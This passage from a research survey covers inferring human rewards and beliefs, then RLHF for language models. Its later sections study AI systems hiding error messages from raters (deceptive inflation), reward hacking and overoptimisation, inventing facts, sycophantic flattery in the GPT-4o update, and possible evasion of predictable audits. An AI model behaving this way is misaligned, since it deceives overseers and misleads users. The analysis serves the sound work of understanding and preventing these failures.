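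In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the person knew the true dynamics. Under that assumption, the person's choices are evidence about places they never visit. If an expert repeatedly takes a long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to move through. They tested SERD on a map made from a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. SERD estimated both the reward and the dynamics from fewer demonstrations than two rival methods needed, and its estimates worked better on a map of another area. This is good evidence for estimating rewards and dynamics together, but it doesn't show that SERD can detect a false belief.

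Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, made the opposite simplification. They allowed the person's beliefs to be wrong but assumed the reward was known in a set of training tasks. Their method searches for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal. An ordinary record of states and actions isn't enough to learn these dynamics directly, because it doesn't show what the person thought would happen.

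Even with known rewards, several beliefs can explain the same actions. For example, if the only task is to reach one target, the person may believe that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by using several tasks with different targets, or by assuming that people know which moves are possible but confuse which action produces which move. In simulation, more tasks made the estimates more accurate. A standard method could then use the learned beliefs to recover rewards from misguided behaviour, while a SERD variant that had to learn beliefs and rewards together did much worse. Reddy and colleagues' method can in principle also work without known rewards, but they found that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

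They also tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. Most people crashed. Their actions fitted a slower version of the game, so the system used that version to predict where a player wanted to go next, then chose the thruster that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, people landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

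This translation needs the believed dynamics, which u could not provide. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped any player, whatever they believed, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the system had found what players believed. In the continuous tasks, the learned dynamics had at most seven adjustable values, and Reddy and colleagues say larger models would need better ways to rule out wrong explanations.

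### Two people who give the same ratings

More data of the same kind can't always separate beliefs from rewards. In a variant of the wet floor example, the short path is worth 10 if the robot stays upright, and the detour is worth 9. A nervous observer who overestimates the risk of slipping but doesn't mind falls much could give the same feedback as a careful owner who knows the risk and minds falls a lot.

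| | Nervous observer | Careful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Believed risk of slipping | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Loss from a fall | 5 | 20 |
| Expected value of the short path | 8 | 8 |
| Probability of the short path in π_H | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Actual value of the short path, if the risk is 0.1 | 9.5 | 8 |

GeReL's rule predicts identical ratings from these two people for any number of demonstrations of this choice, because the ratings depend only on the product of risk and loss. But to serve them, the robot needs the loss itself, since it should take the short path for the nervous observer and the detour for the careful owner.

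Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. If the planner can be anything, every reward is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the same actions. For example, someone who always drinks tea may like tea and choose well, or may like coffee and always choose what they like least.

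Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, even if it seems needlessly complicated. A program that minimises a reward is about as short as one that maximises the negative of that reward. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of instructions, while a realistic account of human biases needs far more detail. They conclude that one has to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply.

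Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies only when the planner is unknown. GeReL specifies the planner in advance, so each combination of reward and beliefs predicts specific ratings. This rules out the tea drinker who always chooses badly, but not the ambiguity between the nervous observer and the careful owner. A false belief can reverse the apparent preference almost as easily as a strange planner can. Someone who wants a robot in room A and knows which door leads there will choose the same door as someone who wants it in room B and has mixed up the doors. Gong and Zhang concede that the ambiguity remains, that learning the dynamics makes it worse and that they rely on their priors to limit it.

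GeReL could still succeed with reversed controls because a grid provides more varied evidence than two doors. Suppose one person wants the robot in the top right corner but has "up" and "down" reversed, while another wants it in the bottom right corner and understands the controls. They give identical ratings in the middle row. In the top row, the confused person wants the robot only to go right, but the other is also happy for it to go down, so ratings from that row can distinguish them.

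Fitting can also mix up the two explanations. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a system that fits both the reward and the dynamics to an expert's actions, without a prior, will raise the reward for those actions and also change the dynamics so that the actions lead to better states. It then can't distinguish a high reward from "falsely optimistic dynamics".

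### Learning how people plan

GeReL's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann depends on specifying the planner correctly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They represented it with a neural network and simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness and overconfidence about likely outcomes. To get around the impossibility result, they added one of two assumptions: either the system was given people's rewards in some tasks, or it started with a planner trained to be optimal and then adjusted it.

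On average, an agent that used the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum reward under the first assumption and 86.4% under the second. Assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0%. Learning the biases helped, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner gave 98.1%, while the learned planners gave between 86% and 89%. The same exact planner gave only 8.7% when the person chose noisily, so a precise model can do very badly when the person doesn't fit it.

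Without either assumption, the system's inferred rewards were almost useless, earning 2.6% of the maximum, but it was the best at predicting what people would do on new maps. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started with an optimal planner. Shah and colleagues don't dwell on this contrast, but it supports the case for u, because explicable behaviour only requires predicting what people will do, and a system can do that well without finding out what anyone wants.

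### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

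Under a further condition, the news is better. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × average KL(person's policy, assumed policy),

where c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds. If the only mistake in the model concerns the person's believed dynamics, the average KL divergence is in turn at most

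2 × number of actions × largest reward × Δ / (1 − γ)².

Δ is the largest total difference, across all states and actions, between the probabilities the person believes and those the model assumes. A more accurate model of those beliefs lowers the limit on the error, but the limit is very loose. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, it is 800 × Δ. If the person believes the risk of a slip is 0.11 and the model assumes they believe it is 0.10, Δ is 0.02 and the limit is 16, far more than such a small mistake would normally cause.

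The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. As they gradually moved the assumed human model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. The theory assumes that only one reward best fits the data, so it applies only after someone has resolved the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

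### Counting what the agent has to learn

On GeReL's grid of 49 squares and four actions, the believed dynamics have 9,604 probabilities. The 49 probabilities for each square and action sum to 1, which leaves 9,408 free numbers. The person's reward adds at most 49 more, while a table of u(s, a) has only 196 values.

This comparison is the most favourable one for u. To cope with changes in the true dynamics, the agent needs a surrogate reward that takes the next state as a third input. A full table then also has 9,604 values, so the saving disappears.

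In return, the agent learns most of the human model. For a given state and action, log π_H is the same whatever happens next, so any difference in u between two outcomes comes from the believed dynamics. If people call a slip the more expected outcome of the short path 40% of the time, the softmax rule implies that they put its odds at 0.4 to 0.6. The nervous observer would pick the slip this often, while the careful owner would pick it only 10% of the time. Expectation comparisons can therefore distinguish these two people where GeReL's ratings can't, provided that people choose in proportion to likelihood. The agent could then infer the loss from a fall by combining the believed risk with π_H.

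Joint learning also requires far fewer parameters if the designer knows something about the structure of people's beliefs. When a robot can only stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring squares, the believed dynamics have at most 784 free parameters. If people believe that moves work the same way on every square, 16 are enough, apart from the effect of walls. Adding the 49 rewards brings the total to 65, fewer than the 196 for u. Similarly, Herman and colleagues' transition model had 45 parameters because all forest squares shared one set of probabilities and all open squares another.

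It is harder to compress u in the same way. People may think that ice is equally slippery everywhere, but whether they expect a robot to turn left on the ice depends on where it is going.

The number of unknowns also doesn't determine how much feedback a system needs. The neural network that Gong and Zhang later used for u has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers alone, but it learned from a limited number of comparisons because networks generalise between similar states. GeReL's conclusions in the coffee study were based on seven ratings per person and relied considerably on its priors.

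### Separating goals from beliefs with a value function

Marklund and Van Roy found a way to learn someone's reward without learning their believed dynamics. They assume that a person judges a clip by what happens in it and by how well they think things will go afterwards:

score = r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The value function V gives the future reward that the person expects from the clip's last state. Adding it to the reward earned during the clip gives the bootstrapped return. A clip that loses 1 point but ends where the person expects to gain 9 scores 8. The person's beliefs affect only V, so they can be wrong without distorting r. On the 7 by 7 grid, r and V together have 245 values, 49 more than u.

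The main theorem assumes that some reward function describes what the person wants over the long run, and that their choices between clips agree with how they imagine each clip would continue. Under these assumptions, any r and V that reproduce all their choices will include a correct r, even if the imagined continuations are wrong.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two artificial humans who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. From short clips, the system recovered the same reward for both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 rewards and 25 values. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V then cancels out.

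The method also works if people add up the rewards within each clip, since V can then be 0 everywhere. But when someone with false beliefs judges each action by its advantage, as in Knox and colleagues' regret model, the learned r reflects those beliefs. V is also only a summary, so by comparing it with the true values, an agent could learn that a person is too optimistic about the left edge of the grid, but not that they think the robot can pass through walls. r and V also aren't enough to work out what the person expects the agent to do, because π_H depends on where they think each action leads.

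Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider people who are mistaken about what an agent has already done. Their example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the system had an accurate model of their beliefs, it could credit their approval to grasping.

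Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as "grasped the ball", rather than probabilities for whole sequences of states. In their model, a person's feedback is found by multiplying the person's reward for each feature by how strongly they believe it is present, then adding the results. If every video makes an evaluator believe equally in a firm grasp and a smooth movement, their feedback reveals only the total reward for the two. A video that looks smooth but shows no grasp would separate the two rewards. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the available observations produce beliefs varied enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

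Using an exact model of the person assumes that the system knows the person's features and beliefs, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the exact model allows, and if the beliefs it includes are varied enough. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

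### What each approach is good for

The table compares u in its original form, without the next state, with the two ways of learning a person's reward.

| Purpose | Surrogate reward u | Reward and believed dynamics | Reward and value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match expectations in the current task | Yes | Yes, by computing π_H | No |
| Match expectations after the goal changes | Only with new comparisons | Yes, if the new reward is known | No |
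| Explain a false belief | No | Yes | Can show where the person is wrong, but not why |
| Do what the person wants | No | Yes, if the priors resolve the ambiguity | Yes, if people choose by bootstrapped return |
| Numbers to learn on the 7 by 7 grid | 196 | Up to 9,457 | 245 |

For an agent that performs one task in front of people with stable expectations, u has an advantage not shown in the table, which is that it needs no theory of where those expectations come from. A passenger who expects taxi drivers to speed, but dislikes it, will label the speeding clip as more expected. A joint learner that assumes people expect what they want would infer that this passenger likes speeding or has odd beliefs about the road. The same label is correct training data for u, which only has to represent what the passenger expects.

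Joint learning is easiest to justify when the agent will face many tasks or can talk to people. A belief about slippery floors applies to every delivery a robot makes, so the robot can learn it once and reuse it. An explanation can also resolve the ambiguity that ratings leave. Suppose the robot tells both people in the wet floor example that the true risk of slipping is 0.1. If the nervous observer believes it, the probability of the short path in their π_H rises from 0.27 to 0.62, while the careful owner's stays at 0.27. The robot could then tell the two apart by asking for ratings again.

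None of these studies compares the approaches directly. Gong's dissertation tests joint learning and explicable policy search in separate chapters, and Marklund and Van Roy leave a comparison with GeReL to future work. A fair test would train u and a joint learner on the same expectation comparisons from the same people, then measure how expected each agent's behaviour was before and after the goal moved. The test would also need to include people who expect things they don't want, because artificial humans who plan exactly as the joint learner assumes would give that learner an advantage it might not have with real people.

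## Language models trained on human ratings

Language models are the largest use of rewards learned from human judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual design, a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one score for a whole answer. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry rule as for clips of robots and usually makes a single pass through the comparisons, because the model tends to overfit with more.

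Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

score − λ × KL(current model, earlier model).

Suppose an answer scores 3.0 and the current model is eight times as likely to write it as the earlier version was. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, which leaves 2.79. The penalty discourages the model from writing strange text that happens to score well.

Explicable policy search also combines a reward with a KL divergence, but it uses people's judgements to define the behaviour the agent should match. The engineered reward can outweigh those judgements, as it did when Gong and Zhang's agent took the icy path instead of the sandy one. In the basic method for training language models, people's judgements are the reward. Only the KL term limits their influence, and it keeps the model close to its earlier version without ensuring that its answers are true.

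Another difference is that raters say which answer they prefer, not which one they expected, so their false beliefs count as errors here. If most of them wrongly believe an answer is correct, the model receives reward for giving it.

### What laboratories combine with ratings

Published recipes now combine the reward model with other signals. The clearest example is a checkable reward, which a program gives when, for instance, a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Lambert describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1 model mostly on such problems, then ran a final stage that mixed them with reward models for general preferences. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. A program that compares answers with a known solution won't reward a wrong answer for being persuasive, but many requests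 have no solution to check against.

For those requests, some developers use rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model checks a response against one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

Written principles are the other addition. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a public document on intended behaviour, and whether users like them. Anthropic has a Constitution for its Claude models, and its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model criticised one of the Constitution's rules. Anthropic also uses the Constitution to guide training on example answers, so such a document can shape a model without a reward model.

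These documents show that developers use ratings, checks and principles together, but not how much each contributes. Lambert says the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell how much a leading model in 2026 depends on human ratings.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A person who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read or the commands it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a reward model learns from such a person's ratings. They assume that the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and values the behaviour at its average return under that belief. If comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine the observations, standard training maximises this believed return instead of the true one.

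In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally or with a command that hides error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10. A visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 6 because the rater dislikes concealment.

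Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log shows the drivers and nothing after them, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. The rater therefore expects a total of −2, which is better than the −4 for an admitted failure. The first two columns of numbers below show the results for this case. In the last two, the installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure if the log ends after the drivers.

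| Agent's choice | True return | Believed return | True return, suspicious rater | Believed return, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the more trusting rater, training selects the agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the agent more than the best policy, which raises the agent's believed return above that policy's. The overestimate here averages 1.5 points. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the reward is higher when errors are invisible. Honest logging would earn the higher reward only if the rater were at least 83% sure that a log showing no errors concealed a failure.

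The suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater would then suspect it of hiding something, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail and shows the errors. This is overjustification, in which an agent gets the rater to underestimate it less but ends up with a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

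They prove that, when observations aren't random, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training picks a truly suboptimal policy and the best policy doesn't also maximise the believed return. The reason is that

believed return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If the chosen policy has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return, it must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

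The failures would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Someone who knew that the agent always hides errors would value silence at −5, so honest logging would score higher. An explicable agent would also have an incentive to hide errors if its observer saw only the log, because a failure missing from the log would not surprise the observer. Gong and Zhang exclude this case by assuming that the observer sees every action and state.

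Lang and colleagues also gave the learning system an exact model of the rater's beliefs. In four small simulated cases where standard training had failed, this produced the best policy in three, although one of those successes was luck according to their theory. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the ratings couldn't determine a separate reward for each. An exact model is also hard to obtain, which is why Lang and Forré later looked for ways to do without it. All of these raters were artificial, so the results show the effects of mistaken beliefs but not how often real raters hold them.

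### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert recounts that it agreed enthusiastically with a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

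By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users and attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

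The second account, on 2 May, explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. This resembles raising λ in explicable policy search until people's judgements outweigh the reward that was correcting them.

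OpenAI released the model after its automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of judgement. People who reward an answer because it pleases them will probably also favour a model that gives more such answers.

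OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but that written principle had not been enough to prevent it.

Willison (2025), a software developer, had found the first account thin but compared the second to a good engineering report after a service failure. The second account is strong evidence of what OpenAI changed, when it withdrew the model and which warnings it overrode, because the company knows these things directly and some of them are embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, and said only that each change may have contributed.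 One incident also can't show how often such signals cause trouble.

The episode also does not show that users held mistaken beliefs. A person who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may believe the praise, or may know it is flattery and enjoy it anyway. The rating is the same in both cases. Only the first case fits what Lang and colleagues describe, and the remedy would differ, because better information helps a person who has been misled but not one who likes flattery.

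### When training pushes harder

A small error in a reward matters more as training exploits it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against them and scored the results with the gold model. Beyond some point, further optimisation lowered the gold score, which they called overoptimisation.

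For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model and its training data. With hypothetical values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and falls back to 0 when d is about 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

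These experiments measure how far a learned reward departs from its rater's judgement, not whether that judgement is correct. If the gold model gives a high rating to a confident but wrong answer, the experiment counts that answer as good. Collecting more comparisons would not fix such errors, because it can bring the learned reward closer to the raters' judgement without making that judgement more accurate.

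*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters as the rater. The best achievable gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is exactly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence a designer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a reward based on little data can't support much optimisation.

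The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the answers. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but if most raters share a false belief, the reward model will learn it more reliably from more comparisons.

### Faults that a reward overlooks and faults that it pays for

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in a learned reward is matched by a gain in true quality. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models from both families and defined true quality as the average score of two larger reward models. The unmatched part of the gain is unearned, so if the learned reward rises by 1 standard deviation and true quality by 0.59, 41% of the gain is unearned. At the end of training, the unearned share was between 41% and 66%.

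True quality mostly levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more severe pattern, in which quality eventually gets worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and quality fell more in a trial run with a weaker penalty.

They also asked the models ordinary factual questions, and questions about roughly 300 made-up studies, laws, towns and other things. Each cell in the table gives the Qwen model's result, then the Llama model's.

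| Training | Left factual questions unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10%, 21% | 83%, 95% |
| With the Qwen reward | 10%, 10% | 97%, 100% |
| With the Llama reward | 67%, 98% | 17%, 30% |

Neither reward model could verify facts. Like the rater with the log, they had access to the text but not to the facts behind it. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so the language models invented more of them. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, so the language models often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

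Unlike faults that the learned rewards favoured, sycophancy stayed about as common after training. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations worse in true quality, but the learned rewards scored them about the same as answers that didn't. Raters' mistaken beliefs could either leave a fault in place or make it more common. Someone who can't tell whether a citation is real may have no preference between a real one and a fake, or may prefer the fake because it looks more precise. Only a preference for the fake encourages the model to invent more.

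This extension to people is an inference, since the comparisons in the experiment came from the larger reward models. A reward model can also learn faults that no rater intended. One in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions with known answers. The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training while its training reward rose. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers gained citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

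### Giving the judge better evidence

Wang and colleagues tested audits as a remedy. During training, a random share of answers received the larger models' score instead of the learned reward, minus a penalty if the learned reward was much too high. Raising the share from 2% to 20%, while lowering the penalty to keep its expected value the same, improved the trained model's win rate by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with large penalties were barely better than no audits. Audits that targeted suspicious answers worked no better per audit than random ones. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit, which may be an early sign that models learn to avoid a predictable check.

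An audit can correct a rater's mistaken belief only if the auditor knows something the rater didn't. A second person who reads the same log would make the same mistake about a hidden failure.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore gives the judge tools to run programs and base its verdict on their output. Its system, ReVeR, used models with 4 billion parameters and on average outperformed rubric systems twice that size, most clearly at getting models to follow instructions. Among the rival systems that compared answers in pairs, the one that best predicted people's preferences produced a model that claimed to have followed its instructions but followed them less well than before training. A judge with tools can check whether an answer keeps to a word limit by counting the words, but it has no comparable way to test whether encouragement helped a user.
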